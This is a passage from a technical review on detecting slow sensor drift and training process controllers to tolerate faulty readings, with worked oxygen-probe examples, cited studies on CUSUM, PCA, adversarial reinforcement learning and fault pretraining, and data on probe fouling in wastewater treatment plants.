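### How a drift stays below the limit

Suppose an oxygen probe drifts upwards by 1 mg/L every 30 days. Feedback holds the reading at its setpoint of 2.0 mg/L, so the detector has to compare it with an estimate from other instruments. The gap between the reading and the estimate normally varies with a standard deviation of 0.5 mg/L.

The drift adds only 0.033 mg/L to the gap each day, one-fifteenth of the gap's standard deviation. If the alarm limit is three standard deviations, or 1.5 mg/L, the drift alone takes 45 days to trip the alarm. By then the water contains 0.5 mg/L of oxygen. Random variation will often push the gap over the limit sooner, but that alarm may clear the next day, and an operator may dismiss it.

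An out-of-distribution detector, which tests whether an input differs from the training data, may not react to slow drift. After 15 days the reading is still 2.0 mg/L, and in the simple air-flow model from earlier the blowers supply about 7% less air. The plant probably needs that little air on many nights, so each value lies well within the training range, and only the combination of reading and air flow is slightly wrong.

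Ensembles have a different weakness, because their members usually share the faulty input. Suppose three models estimate the ammonium level and weight the oxygen reading by 0.78, 0.80 and 0.82. A bias of 1 mg/L shifts their average by 0.80 but widens the gap between the highest and lowest estimates by only 0.04. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026), which tests uncertainty estimates for engineering simulations, warns that highly correlated models give narrow uncertainty even when their shared prediction is wrong.

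Khan and Šiljak (2026), in *Nothing to Disagree About*, measured a related failure in three models that predict how a simulated robot pushes a block. When the floor became slippery, the error in the predicted position almost tripled, but the models' disagreement fell by 23%. An alarm based on disagreement flagged 2% of the runs, below its normal false-alarm rate of 5%. The models made little use of how the block had responded to earlier pushes, so none of them had the information that would have revealed the change. Comparing each prediction with the next camera image worked much better, because the error between them doubled. The experiment changed the physics rather than a sensor, but models that all rely on one drifting probe also lack the information needed to reveal the drift.

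Ensemble disagreement can detect some sensor faults. *Attribution and Uncertainty Behavior of Learned Residual Gyro Correction for Gyro-Stellar Estimation* (2026) trained an ensemble to correct a spacecraft's gyroscope, and its disagreement rose steadily as the researchers disturbed the data more strongly. This may be because the disturbances produced inputs unlike the training data, whereas slow drift often does not.

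The detector can also adapt to the fault. If it compares today's gap with the average of the past 7 days, that average trails the drift by about three and a half days. The difference therefore stays at about 0.12 mg/L, far below the limit of 1.5, however long the drift continues. Engineers use rolling averages because they also adjust to seasonal changes and new operating conditions, which would otherwise cause false alarms.

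*Optimal training-conditional regret for online conformal prediction* (2026) explains that a gradual change in the data breaks exchangeability, so the guarantee behind conformal intervals no longer holds. In Choi (2026), *Conformal Prediction with Stable Measurement Mechanisms*, intervals for inexpensive air-quality sensors contained the true value much less often than intended when carried over from spring to autumn or from one year to the next.

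Adaptive versions restore the intended rate by changing the width. *OmniST* (2026), a forecasting method for sensor networks, uses this rule, where α is the target share of misses:

new α = old α + γ × (α − miss)

The α on each side of the first equals sign is the working value, which sets the current width of the interval. The α in brackets stays at the target, and "miss" is 1 if the last reading fell outside the interval and 0 if not. With a target of 10% and γ = 0.01, each miss lowers the working value by 0.009, which widens the interval, and each hit raises it by 0.001. Nine hits offset one miss, so the long-run miss rate settles at 10%.

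When a sensor drifts, an adaptive interval widens until it again contains 90% of the sensor's readings. This is useful in forecasting, but in fault detection it can hide the evidence of drift. The method measures coverage only against those readings, so its guarantee applies to what the probe reports, not to the oxygen in the water. Engineers who use adaptive intervals should therefore also plot their width, since a steady increase may be the only sign of the drift.

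### Cumulative-sum tests

A cumulative-sum test (CUSUM) keeps a running total of deviations, much as DMCplus does. If *z* is today's gap in standard deviations, the test calculates

new sum = the larger of 0 and (old sum + *z* − *k*)

and sounds an alarm when the sum exceeds a limit *H*. The allowance *k*, often 0.5, makes the sum fall back to zero when nothing is wrong. A second sum with the sign of *z* reversed watches for downward drift.

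In the oxygen example, *z* grows by 0.067 a day, so it exceeds the allowance from day 8, and the sum then grows by more each day. The table compares limits of 4 and 8 with the simpler tests. The alarm days do not account for random variation, and the false-alarm figures assume that each day's gap is independent and normally distributed.

| Test on the daily gap | Day of alarm | Bias by then | Average time between false alarms |
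|---|---|---|---|
| Three standard deviations, fixed baseline | 45 | 1.5 mg/L | 1 year |
| CUSUM, *H* = 4, fixed baseline | 18 | 0.6 mg/L | 5.5 months |
| CUSUM, *H* = 8, fixed baseline | 23 | 0.77 mg/L | 26 years |
| Either test, 7-day moving baseline | Never | Keeps growing | As above or longer |

Lowering *H* from 8 to 4 detects the drift five days sooner but causes far more false alarms. A plant with 100 such probes would have a false alarm about every two days with *H* = 4, compared with about one every three months with *H* = 8. Real plants would probably have more false alarms than this, because a high value one day is often followed by another the next. A CUSUM does not fix the problem with the moving baseline, because the steady difference from that baseline, 0.12 mg/L, is only 0.23 standard deviations, less than the allowance of 0.5.

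*Detectability of Subtle Anomalies in Dynamical Systems via Log-Likelihood Ratio* (2026) studies a related test, which adds up how much better a fault model explains each measurement than a healthy model does. It derives a bound on the number of measurements the test needs. In the simplest case, where the fault is a constant bias and the noise is independent, halving the bias quadruples the number of measurements needed for the same reliability.

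The trade-off between fast detection and false alarms is harsher on real recordings. Klymenko (2026), in *Distinguishing Process Change, Instrument Fault and Data-Path Corruption in Streaming Telemetry*, compared three detectors on recordings from a water-circulation rig with deliberately disturbed valves and pumps. A CUSUM on the raw readings caught all 33 disturbances with a median delay of 5 seconds, but raised about 180 false alarms an hour. Comparing each reading with the previous 300 also caught all 33, with a delay of 35 seconds and 11 false alarms an hour. Klymenko's combination of several detectors missed one disturbance, with a delay of 15 seconds and 46 false alarms an hour.

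Klymenko's combination runs its CUSUM on the gap between each reading and the output of a Kalman filter that follows the signal. The filter also follows slow drift, which is the weakness of adaptive baselines described above. With Klymenko's settings, a drift of 0.02 noise standard deviations per second produces a gap that settles at about 0.45, just below the allowance. In tests on simulated signals, the slow drifts and process changes that every detector missed had gaps that stayed within the limits.

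Detecting a drift does not show whether the sensor or the process caused it. Klymenko proves that if a sensor drifts no faster than the process itself can change, its readings alone are not enough to distinguish the drift from a real trend. With one signal, the program attributed only 2 of the 207 simulated drifts it detected to the sensor, and most to the process. With a second signal that measured how fast the real quantity was changing, it attributed 198 of 213 to the sensor.

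In a plant, a tank's mass balance could provide a second signal for its level. Klymenko's simulated second signal had no bias, but a real flowmeter can be biased, which could make a healthy level sensor appear to drift.

A trend can also have a legitimate cause that no instrument measures. *Towards Differentiating Between Failures and Domain Shifts in Industrial Data Streams* (2026) notes that a new product and a developing failure can look alike in the data, which makes them hard to tell apart with methods that only detect change.

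### Simulated plants with PCA detectors

In simulations, PCA finds drift within hours or minutes. In *Data Driven Detection of Different Dissolved Oxygen Sensor Faults*, Luca, Simon-Várhelyi and colleagues (2021) modelled a municipal wastewater plant whose PI controller held the oxygen at 2 mg/L. Their PCA detector learned eight components from 40 days of fault-free data on 20 process variables. They then simulated faults in the oxygen sensor, one at a time.

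| Fault | Size | Approximate time to detection |
|---|---|---|
| Bias | +1.5 mg/L | Among the fastest |
| Complete failure | Stuck at 0.1 or 6 mg/L | Among the fastest |
| Fixed value | Stuck at 2.2 mg/L | 1.5 hours |
| Wrong gain | Reads 40% too high | 3 hours |
| Loss of accuracy | Random errors of up to 2.5 mg/L | 4 hours |
| Drift | 0.05 mg/L, apparently per day | 5.5 or 8.75 hours |

SPE was the more effective statistic for drift. If the drift rate was per day, the sensor was off by less than 0.02 mg/L after 8.75 hours, an error that a real probe's noise would normally hide. The simulated plant ran in dry weather, which probably made fault-free operation unusually regular. The 20 variables also included the amounts of different bacteria in the sludge, which a real plant would have to estimate. Luca and colleagues cite an earlier study of a clogging oxygen sensor in which several versions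 of PCA took more than a day to detect the fault.

In *An Embedded Fault Detection, Isolation, and Accommodation System*, Alhamad, Abubaker and colleagues simulated a refinery column that separates heavy oil, under both PI control and MPC. They introduced faults in the measurement of the top product's quality and monitored the process with two PCA statistics, SPE and T². Both statistics detected a sudden bias of 0.5 within 5 minutes. When the fault was a drift that grew to 0.5 over 200 minutes, SPE took 25 minutes to detect it and T² took 29, by which time the drift had reached about 0.06 and 0.07 respectively. The SPE delay was the same under both types of control.

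This drift was very fast. At the same sensitivity, a drift that took 30 days to reach 0.5 would go undetected for almost four days. The researchers set the alarm limit at 95% confidence, so in theory one healthy reading in 20 would exceed it. They report no false-alarm rate. They also note that the detector flags real disturbances as faults unless the training data include them.

Feedback affects which statistic reacts first. In *OperAItor* (2026), a pressure sensor in a simulated chemical process developed a bias at minute 15. SPE rose first because the reading no longer matched the others, and the detector confirmed a fault within a minute. T² responded strongly only at about minute 47, after the controller had acted on the biased reading and changed the plant's operating conditions. The program that diagnosed the cause sometimes confused the bias with a blocked vent because their early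 symptoms were similar.

### Drift detection on real plant data

Results on ordinary plant records are much weaker. *Data-Driven Drift Detection in Real Process Tanks* (Hansen, Hansen and colleagues, 2022) used records from five tanks at three wastewater plants. The researchers first tried PCA, but changes in control settings altered the patterns it relied on. They also tried to label the faulty periods by hand but failed, partly because operators sometimes changed the settings instead of calibrating a sensor.

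The chosen method was the local outlier factor, which compares how isolated a data point is with how isolated its nearest neighbours are. Each point consisted of one day's average flow, ammonium, nitrate and oxygen, and the method compared it with its 20 nearest neighbours from the previous 99 days. A score near 1 is normal, and the alarm limit was 2.

The method raised 77 alarms across the five tanks. Only seven had drift as their main cause, six of them in one tank, where the air switched on and off according to the ammonium reading. Most of the others came from high flow or high concentrations. The method generally missed downward drift, partly because good treatment also produces low readings. Without reliable labels, nobody knows how many drifts it missed.

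The choice of neighbours helps explain the weak result. If a sensor drifts steadily and little else changes, the 20 days most like today are the last 20 days, which contain almost the same error. Those days are about as close to their own neighbours as today is to them, so the score stays near 1 even though the window reaches back more than three months. Hansen and colleagues observed that drift already in the window made further drift look less abnormal.

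At the plant with two tanks and the most alarms, the researchers removed alarms that occurred in both tanks at once, which probably had an outside cause such as rain. This raised drift's share of the alarms from 21% to 56% in one tank and from 4% to 17% in the other. The researchers also recommend that plants log every calibration and change of settings, but note that a plant disciplined enough to do this may already maintain its sensors well enough not to need the detector.

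### Testing the sensor actively

Another approach is to deliberately disturb the sensor or the process and check the response. Samuelsson (2021), in *Sensor Fault Detection and Process Monitoring in Water Resource Recovery Facilities*, tested this on oxygen probes covered with a bacterial film. The probes already had an automatic cleaning system that blew air at them for 20 seconds. The air briefly raises the oxygen around the probe, and the film changes how the reading rises and falls over the next minute. Because the disturbance affects only the probe, the test distinguishes a sensor fault from a change in the process.

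An earlier version of the test could detect a bias above 1.0 mg/L. The new target was 0.5 mg/L, which the probe in the example above would reach after 15 days. This was difficult under realistic conditions because the detectors had only one day of healthy data, or 12 air pulses, to learn the normal response from after each manual cleaning. Samuelsson set the alarm limits using data from a separate period, aiming for false alarms on 10% of healthy pulses.

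The table shows results for an optical probe in four later periods. "Detected" is the share of pulses that raised an alarm when the bias exceeded 0.5 mg/L. The Gaussian process is the best of four versions.

| Method | Detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Average pulse shape and its normal spread | 83–100% | 2–65% |
| Time to reach 63% of the peak | 59–98% | 2–22% |
| The same, corrected for the starting oxygen level | 26–98% | 2–21% |
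| PCA, standard version | 23–96% | 14–67% |
| Gaussian process | 0.5–95% | 0.3–3% |

The two simplest methods did at least as well as the advanced ones, but no method was consistent from one period to the next. The main difficulty was setting the alarm limit. PCA separated clean probes from grease-coated ones almost perfectly when Samuelsson chose the best limit afterwards, but with a limit fixed in advance, it raised false alarms on up to two-thirds of healthy pulses.

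The choice of the 12 training pulses affected false alarms as much as the choice of method did. On a second type of probe, replacing three of the pulses with ones from a wider range of oxygen levels cut one method's false alarms from 41% to 1%. In another period, narrowing the range raised its false alarms from 6% to 52%. Some alarm limits could not meet the 10% false-alarm target because the probe recorded only whole seconds, which gave many healthy pulses identical rise times. A 1% target would require at least 100 healthy pulses, or more than eight days of data.

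Samuelsson suggests waiting for several alarms in a row. If false alarms were independent, a rate of 4% per pulse would produce three in a row only about once in 16,000 attempts, but waiting for the third would add four hours of delay. At a rate of 65%, three in a row would still occur more than a quarter of the time, so waiting does not fix a badly chosen limit.

The test also takes the probe out of use for two or three minutes, and frequent blasts wear the probe out. Because the test depends on the film changing the shape of the response, it could miss a plain calibration offset. For ammonium sensors, Hansen and colleagues suggest disturbing the process instead, by aerating the tank at night until the reading stops falling. If the bacteria have by then removed nearly all the ammonium, the remaining reading is roughly the sensor's bias.

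## Training controllers to tolerate faulty and missing inputs

Because detectors can miss a slow drift for weeks, engineers may also include faulty readings in the controller's training. This usually requires a simulator, and most tests so far have used robots and vehicles rather than process plants.

### Random faults, dropout and masks

The simplest method is to inject random faults during training. For a policy that learns by reinforcement learning, it works like this:

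1. At the start of each simulated run, the program decides at random whether to include a fault. If so, it picks a sensor, a type of fault, a size and a starting time.
2. At each step, it alters that sensor's reading and passes the altered reading to the policy.
3. The policy chooses an action, and the simulated plant moves on from its true state.
4. The program calculates the score from the true state.
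5. After many runs, it adjusts the policy to raise the average score.

Step 4 is essential because a policy scored on the faulty reading would learn to hold that reading at the setpoint, as a PI controller does. Plant records are hard to use for this training because they contain readings but not true values. Turan and Jäschke's column controller, described earlier, learned from a version of this method in which every error stayed constant throughout a run.

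Sensor dropout removes whole sensors at random and usually replaces their readings with the training average. In *Simple Masked Training Strategies Yield Control Policies That Are Robust*, Skand, Pandit and colleagues (2025) dropped groups of sensors while training robots to walk on two legs and handle objects. The policies tolerated sensor failures in simulation and on real robots, and training took little longer than usual.

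Dropout makes a model spread its reliance over several sensors. In the earlier example of two thermometers, the more accurate one had a weight of 0.9 and the other 0.1. Suppose the true temperature varies around 150 °C with a standard deviation of 2 °C, and training replaces each reading with 150 °C a fifth of the time. The best linear weights are then about 0.58 and 0.53. A bias of +1.0 °C in the better thermometer now raises the estimate by 0.58 °C instead of 0.9 °C. But the weights add up to about 1.1, so when both thermometers work, a real rise of 2 °C raises the estimate by about 2.2 °C.

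A mask avoids this loss of accuracy. It is an extra input for each sensor, set to 1 if the reading is present and 0 if it is missing, so the model can distinguish a missing reading from a real 150 °C. The model can then use weights of 0.9 and 0.1 when both thermometers work, and rely entirely on the remaining one when the other is missing. But a biased thermometer still has a mask of 1, so a bias of 1.0 °C in the thermometer weighted 0.9 again moves the estimate by 0.9 °C. A mask therefore helps only with loud faults, and only if a quality flag or a detector sets it correctly.

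### Training against the worst-case error

Random faults rarely include the most harmful combination of errors. To study that worst case, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, introduced the state-adversarial decision process, which adds an adversary to the usual reinforcement-learning problem. When the plant is in state *s*, the adversary shows the policy another state ν(*s*) from an allowed set *B*(*s*). The policy acts on ν(*s*), but the plant still evolves from *s*.

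For a distillation column, *B*(*s*) might contain every set of readings within 0.3 °C of the true temperatures. A constant bias of 0.2 °C is one possible adversary. The theory assumes that the error depends only on the present state, so it doesn't formally cover drift, which depends on time, or a stuck reading, which depends on the past.

The paper proves that a policy without memory cannot always be the best in every state, because protecting one state may mean accepting a worse result in another. It also limits the damage:

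largest loss in expected score ≤ α × largest change in the action probabilities

The change is the largest shift in action probabilities that an allowed error can cause, on a scale from 0 to 1. α depends on the rewards and on the discount factor, which sets how much future rewards count. The limit is very loose. If each reward lies between 0 and 1 and the discount factor is 0.99, the total score cannot exceed 100, but α is almost 20,000, so the limit is useful only if the change is less than about 0.005.

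It works better as a guide to training. For each state the policy visits, the program searches the set *B*(*s*) for the readings that change the action most, then adds the size of that change to the training objective as a penalty. If a policy opens a cooling valve by 10 percentage points per degree, an error of 0.3 °C moves the valve by 3 points. If the penalty reduces the response to 4 points per degree, the same error moves the valve by only 1.2 points, but the policy also responds less to a real rise of 0.3 °C, which is the same trade-off as with loop gain.

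Training on worst-case errors without the penalty can fail badly. A simulated hopping robot's score on healthy data fell from 3,168 to 174 when half of the training steps contained errors, and to 6 when all of them did.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021) also trained the adversary in a follow-up, *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*. While the policy stays fixed, a second neural network learns which errors reduce the score most. The policy then learns to cope with those errors, and the two steps repeat. The table shows scores for a simulated running robot. The errors could reach 0.15 in every input at once, on a normalized scale where 1 is roughly one standard deviation.

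| Training | Healthy inputs | Worst attack found |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 7,117 | −660 |
| Standard, policy with memory | 5,609 | −886 |
| Penalty on changes in action | 3,632 | 3,028 |
| Learned adversary, policy with memory | 5,766 | 2,485 |
| Learned adversary, memory and penalty | 6,157 | 4,806 |

Memory alone did not help. The penalty alone gave good protection but halved the score on healthy inputs, while the combination in the last row lowered it by only 13%. The effect on the healthy score also depends on the task. For a simulated humanoid in the 2020 study, the penalty raised it from 5,271 to 6,624.

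Unlike most plant faults, these errors are small, affect every sensor, and can change at each step. The recalibrated feed thermometer described earlier shifted by four standard deviations, more than 25 times the limit in this test. A much larger *B*(*s*) would cover such a shift, but could leave the policy hardly responding to the thermometer.

### Pretraining on sensor failures

A model can also learn to repair its inputs before it learns its main task. Brandt, Puetz and colleagues (2025) used this method in *From Faults to Features* for a soft sensor that estimates a car's sideways velocity. The sensor has 11 inputs, including engine speed, steering-wheel angle and acceleration, and uses 20 readings of each, spanning one second in total.

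1. The program corrupts about a tenth of the readings in each one-second window, on average the equivalent of one whole sensor.
2. It replaces them with the sensor's average, adds a constant bias of up to three standard deviations, or adds random noise as large as the signal's normal variation.
3. A transformer network reconstructs the original readings. Only its errors on the corrupted readings count.
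4. After 600 passes through the data, the researchers freeze this network and train a small second network to estimate the velocity from its output.

The data came from a 1963 Corvette raced in 2013. The researchers tested the model on the training track and on a new one, with one faulty sensor at a time. It handled a bias of one standard deviation better than a model without pretraining. It also did well when a signal doubled in size, a fault it had not been trained on. The improvement under noise was small. On data without faults, it was more accurate than the model without pretraining on the training track and about equal on the new one.

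A third model was pretrained in the usual way, learning only to reconstruct readings that had been replaced by their average. It handled that fault best, but this pretraining did not prepare it for biased readings. On the new track, a bias hurt it more than it hurt the model without pretraining.

Brandt and colleagues then used the method in a closed loop. A modified Lexus LC 500 drove itself around a test area while a soft sensor estimated its sideslip angle, the angle between where the car points and where it is moving. The car's controller acted on this estimate, and the researchers corrupted one wheel-speed sensor at a time. With a model that had not been pretrained, the safety driver had to take over after a few seconds in the first attempt, and the car crossed the virtual track limits in the second. With the pretrained model, the car stayed stable except when the forward-velocity sensor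 failed.

This evidence is valuable because the faults affected a real machine under feedback control, but it comes from only a few runs with one car. The training also left out drift, because over one second a drift looks like a constant bias. The researchers suggest adding more types of fault when windows are longer or sampling is slower, as would be the case in most process plants.

### Results on a process benchmark

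In a later benchmark, *Reliable Virtual Sensing*, Brandt, Puetz and colleagues (2026) compared soft sensors on nine datasets, including one from the Tennessee Eastman process, a widely used simulation of a chemical plant. They applied ten types of fault to one sensor at a time, at 20 levels of severity. They used the same transformer network for worst-case training, sensor dropout and the pretraining method above.

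The table shows their averages over the nine datasets, scaled so that the untreated transformer's error is 1.00 in each column. CatBoost, a model that combines many decision trees, had no special training.

| Model | Error on healthy data | Error under faults |
|---|---|---|
| Untreated transformer | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| With worst-case training | 1.33 | 0.97 |
| With sensor dropout | 1.27 | 1.10 |
| With pretraining on faults | 1.20 | 0.89 |
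| CatBoost | 0.98 | 0.79 |

All three methods made the transformer less accurate on healthy data, and only pretraining clearly reduced its error under faults. Choosing a different type of model helped more than any of the three methods. The dropout method may have removed too many sensors, about half of them in a typical training example.

The untreated transformer's error rose by 72% on average when a sensor was faulty. By these figures, the pretrained version has the lower average error only if some sensor is faulty more than about half the time. A model with dozens of inputs may have a faulty sensor that often, though most of its faults would be milder than those in the benchmark. An average also gives little weight to rare, large errors, and a plant may accept worse everyday accuracy to avoid them.

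On the Tennessee Eastman data, the soft sensor estimated one concentration from 33 process variables. Faults raised the untreated transformer's error by only 1%, compared with 23% for the pretrained version. But the untreated model's error on healthy data was already about 80% of that of always guessing the average concentration, so it had little accuracy to lose. Under faults, the pretrained model was 12% worse than always guessing the average. The researchers had kept most of the pretraining settings from the car study, which may explain part of the poor result.

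Dropout worked much better when a detector had already found the fault. When the faulty reading was replaced with its training average, the dropout-trained model's error rose by only 3.4% across the nine datasets. That error was still about 31% above the untreated transformer's error on healthy data.

Like SensorFault-Bench, the forecasting test described earlier, this benchmark does not test feedback control. PC-Gym, Bloor and colleagues' set of simulated process-control tasks for reinforcement learning, could provide the missing closed-loop tests.

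### What memory can and cannot infer

A policy with memory can use earlier readings to work out what is wrong with the present one. In *When Sensors Fail*, Vogt-Lowell, Tsiligkaridis and colleagues (2026) added sequence-processing networks, including transformers, to a standard reinforcement-learning method so that the policy could infer missing information during long sensor failures. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021) explained that when readings go wrong in a fixed way, the true state is partly hidden, and the best action generally depends on past readings and actions. In a small grid world, false position readings repeatedly led a policy without memory into a trap, but a controller with eight memory states almost cancelled their effect.

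Engineers can train a policy to infer a hidden sensor bias by drawing a new bias for each simulated run, keeping it constant throughout the run, and giving the policy its recent readings and actions. They can also give the true fault to the critic, a network that estimates future scores during training. *Privileged Critic Training Enables Sensor-Free Thruster Fault Adaptation in End-to-End RL* (2026) uses this method for thruster faults. The policy does not receive the true fault, and after training it runs without the critic, so it needs no fault sensor. A simulator could supply the true sensor bias to a critic in the same way.

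There is a limit that no training can remove. In the oxygen tank, let *x* be the true oxygen level and *K* the effectiveness of the air supply:

rate of change of *x* = *K* × air × (9 − *x*) − load

The load is the rate at which the bacteria use oxygen, and no instrument measures it. If the probe reads 1 mg/L too high, the reading is *y* = *x* + 1. Substituting *x* = *y* − 1 gives

rate of change of *y* = *K* × air × (9 − *y*) − (load − *K* × air)

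This is the equation for a healthy probe in a tank with a lighter load. So any history of readings and air flows from a tank with a biased probe could also come from one with a healthy probe, as long as the lighter load is possible. A policy's action depends only on its inputs, so it must respond the same way in both situations, even with a larger network, a longer memory or more training data.

Training can only find a compromise based on how common each situation was in the simulated runs. Suppose the two histories look equally normal and 10% of the matching runs had the biased probe. The policy with the smallest average squared error then aims for a reading of 2.1 mg/L instead of 2.0. The water contains slightly too much oxygen if the probe is healthy, but only 1.1 mg/L if it is biased, so the policy has corrected just a tenth of the 1.0 mg/L error.

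A history can still make one explanation more likely. A jump of 1 mg/L within a second is probably a probe fault, because the water cannot change that fast, but a slow drift could be either a fault or a real change. A policy can also learn that very light loads are rare and treat readings that suggest one as a sign of sensor bias, but it will then respond wrongly when the load really is that light.

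Certainty requires information from outside this history. It can come from another measurement, such as an ammonium analyzer at the outlet, or from a physical balance, if engineers measure the incoming flow and pollution well enough to calculate the load. It can also come from a deliberate test. If the controller briefly raises the air flow, the oxygen initially climbs about 14% faster when the true level is 1.0 mg/L than when it is 2.0 mg/L, because the gap to saturation is 8 mg/L instead of 7 mg/L.

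The test requires a known value of *K*, which changes if the air diffusers clog. The load could also change at the same moment, so the controller would have to repeat the test at irregular times. A learned policy could in principle run such tests itself. Bloor and colleagues describe agents for batch processes that control the plant while actively identifying its parameters.

### The self-correcting water agent

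A simulated irrigation system shows how much an independent reference can help. In *Achieving Long-Term Autonomy*, Monroy, Paco and colleagues (2025) trained two agents to water soil, using climate data from Arequipa, Peru. Every hour, each agent could give a short pulse of water, a long pulse or none. One agent received only the reading of a drifting moisture sensor. The other also received the moisture predicted by a digital twin, a simulation that runs alongside the real system.

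Both agents trained on data from 2024, then ran without further learning on data from 2015 to 2023. The target moisture was 0.6, and the sensor drifted upwards by 0.001 per day.

| Result over nine years | Sensor only | Sensor and twin |
|---|---|---|
| Total reward | 57,556 | 415,662 |
| Typical (RMS) error in moisture | 0.476 | 0.224 |
| Water used | 156 | 716 |

The agent with the twin earned 7.2 times as much reward as the other agent. The other agent worked well for about 500 days, but then the rising sensor reading made the soil look wet, and the agent almost stopped watering.

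But the twin's prediction was the simulator's true moisture, so the second agent had the correct value among its inputs. Monroy and colleagues say that the agent learned to ignore the sensor. The experiment therefore shows that reinforcement learning can find the better of two inputs, not that an agent can estimate and correct drift. An agent given only the twin's prediction would have been a useful comparison. Even with the true moisture as an input, the second agent's typical error was more than a third of the target.

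A real digital twin also has errors. If it overestimated drying by 0.001 per day, its error could at first grow as fast as the sensor's. Engineers normally correct a twin with sensor readings, but correcting this one with the drifting sensor would mean it was no longer independent of that sensor. Monroy and colleagues leave imperfect twins to future work.

The drift was also unusually easy to catch. After nine years it had reached about 3.3, more than five times the target moisture. If the moisture scale runs from 0 to 1, soil at the target would read above 1 after about 400 days, and a simple range check would reject that reading before the first agent's performance collapsed.

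A faulty sensor can also make a twin inaccurate. *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (2026) describes a simulated reactor in which language-model agents propose new setpoints after a fault, and a twin tests each one before the plant uses it. The example faults are a weak pump and a restricted cooling valve. If a thermometer were biased instead, a twin that started from the plant's readings would start at the wrong temperature and might approve an unsafe setpoint.

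### Unfamiliar faults and hidden failures

Training a controller to tolerate one type of fault only partly prepares it for another. In *Blackout vs. Freeze* (2026), researchers trained a camera-guided robot with a black image in place of a camera's view in 20% of the training samples, then tested it with frozen images. The training raised the robot's success rate from 2.7% to 53.0% when the camera that views the whole scene froze, and from zero to only 30.0% when the wrist camera froze. A plant that trains its controller on missing readings should expect similarly partial tolerance when a reading sticks. Engineers can estimate how well a controller will handle unfamiliar faults by keeping some types of fault out of training and using them only for testing.

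A controller that works well despite a failed instrument removes the symptoms that would have led someone to repair it. Suppose a controller needs only one of its two thermometers, and each fails on average once every five years. The chance that the second fails before the first is replaced is about 0.8% if replacement takes two weeks, but about 18% if nobody notices the first failure for a year.

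The obvious remedy is for the controller to report the faults it infers. A policy trained with a privileged critic compensates through its weights, so it produces no separate fault estimate to report. *Uncovering Vulnerability of Vision-Language-Action Models under Joint-Level Physical Faults* (2026) describes a more suitable design for a robot arm. A recurrent network first learns to detect from recent motion whether a joint is faulty and which one, and the controller then uses the network's output to correct its movements. In a plant, a similar network could identify the suspect sensor and estimate its bias, and software could send both results to the maintenance team. Nian (2020), in *Machine Learning for Industrial Processes*, separates fault detection from control further, using a learned fault detector alongside a reinforcement-learning controller for a distillation tower.

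Engineers can also limit how large a bias the controller may compensate for, and for how long, before an operator has to confirm it. The report must include only conclusions that the data can support. For the oxygen tank, it would list two possible explanations, a probe reading 1 mg/L too high or a load about 12% lighter than usual, and include a request for a technician to check the water with a portable meter.

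## Fouled probes in water and wastewater treatment

The oxygen probe in that example hangs in a tank full of bacteria, which also grow on the probe. Researchers have measured how fast the resulting error grows at working plants and simulated how it affects the air supply. Some of the clearest figures on the effects of silent faults therefore come from wastewater treatment.

### How an ammonium controller sets the air supply

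Bacteria in aerated tanks convert the ammonium in wastewater into nitrate, a process called nitrification. Other bacteria convert the nitrate into nitrogen gas, but only where there is little oxygen. Many plants therefore put an unaerated tank first and pump nitrate-rich water back to it from the end of the aerated section. *Analysis of integrated hard and soft sensors for process control and monitoring* (Cecconi, 2020) puts aeration at 45% to 75% of a plant's energy use.

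The simplest controller holds the oxygen at a fixed setpoint. To save energy, some plants add a second controller that measures ammonium and chooses the oxygen setpoint. When ammonium rises above its setpoint, this second controller raises the oxygen setpoint, and the oxygen controllers increase the airflow. Engineers limit how far the oxygen setpoint can move, because too little oxygen slows nitrification and too much wastes electricity.

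*Sensor bias impact on efficient aeration control during diurnal load variations* (Samuelsson, Olsson and colleagues, 2021) models such a system at Stockholm's Henriksdal plant, which can treat a load equivalent to that of 750,000 people. The ammonium setpoint is 1.0 mg/L, and the oxygen setpoint can move between 1.0 and 3.8 mg/L. With the model's tuning, a 0.5 mg/L rise in the ammonium reading immediately raises the oxygen setpoint by 2.0 mg/L, if the limits allow it. A probe that suddenly reads 0.5 mg/L too high has the same effect.

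### What fouling does to the probes

| Probe | Effect of fouling | Approximate size |
|---|---|---|
| Oxygen, electrochemical | Mostly reads low | −1 mg/L after a month |
| Oxygen, optical | Read high in one study, low in another | +1 mg/L after 14 days |
| Ammonium, left uncleaned | Reads low | −0.11 mg/L per day |
| Ammonium, cleaned twice a week | Reads low | −0.01 mg/L per day |

The oxygen figures come from a seven-month test at Stockholm's Bromma plant, published in 2018 and included in Samuelsson's thesis. The researchers put one optical and one electrochemical probe near the plant's own probes and let biofilm grow on them, cleaning them only with a blast of air every two hours. The optical probe, which measures how oxygen dims a glowing coating, read too high in all six test periods. Its error grew steadily at first, then much faster after 10 to 28 days. The electrochemical probe,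 which measures the oxygen that passes through a membrane, mostly read too low, and its error grew more slowly. The table uses the rounded figures that Samuelsson and colleagues gave later. The original study reports errors of up to 0.8 mg/L for the electrochemical probe.

The type of probe alone does not predict the direction of the error. An earlier Swedish study found that an optical probe read 0.6 and 0.8 mg/L too low after two one-month tests. Bacteria in the film use up oxygen before it reaches the sensing surface, which could explain a low reading but not a high one. In one period at Bromma, cleaning a reference probe changed the measured bias, so part of the apparent drift came from the reference.

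The season also affects how quickly the error grows. In summer, the optical probe reached an error of 0.3 mg/L in less than a week, while in winter the electrochemical probe took more than 60 days. Many plants clean all their probes every week or two, which may be too seldom for an optical probe in summer and more often than necessary for an electrochemical probe in winter.

Many plants measure ammonium with an ion-selective probe. Its membrane binds ammonium and produces a voltage that depends on the logarithm of the concentration. Cecconi tested such probes for a year in an aeration tank in Orange County, California. In three 20-day trials, she measured the effect of fouling by leaving one probe uncleaned beside another that she cleaned twice a week. At the rate she found, an uncleaned probe reads 1 mg/L too low after about nine days. A regularly cleaned probe takes about 100 days to drift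 that far, so it still needs recalibrating about every three months.

Potassium and sodium also bind to the membrane. Either 22 mg/L of potassium or 1,000 mg/L of sodium raises the reading as much as 1 mg/L of ammonium does. The wastewater contained about 18 mg/L of potassium and 225 mg/L of sodium, which together would add about 1 mg/L to an uncorrected reading. A second electrode corrects for potassium. Calibration against a wastewater sample removes only the average effect of sodium, whose concentration varied between 180 and 270 mg/L within a week.

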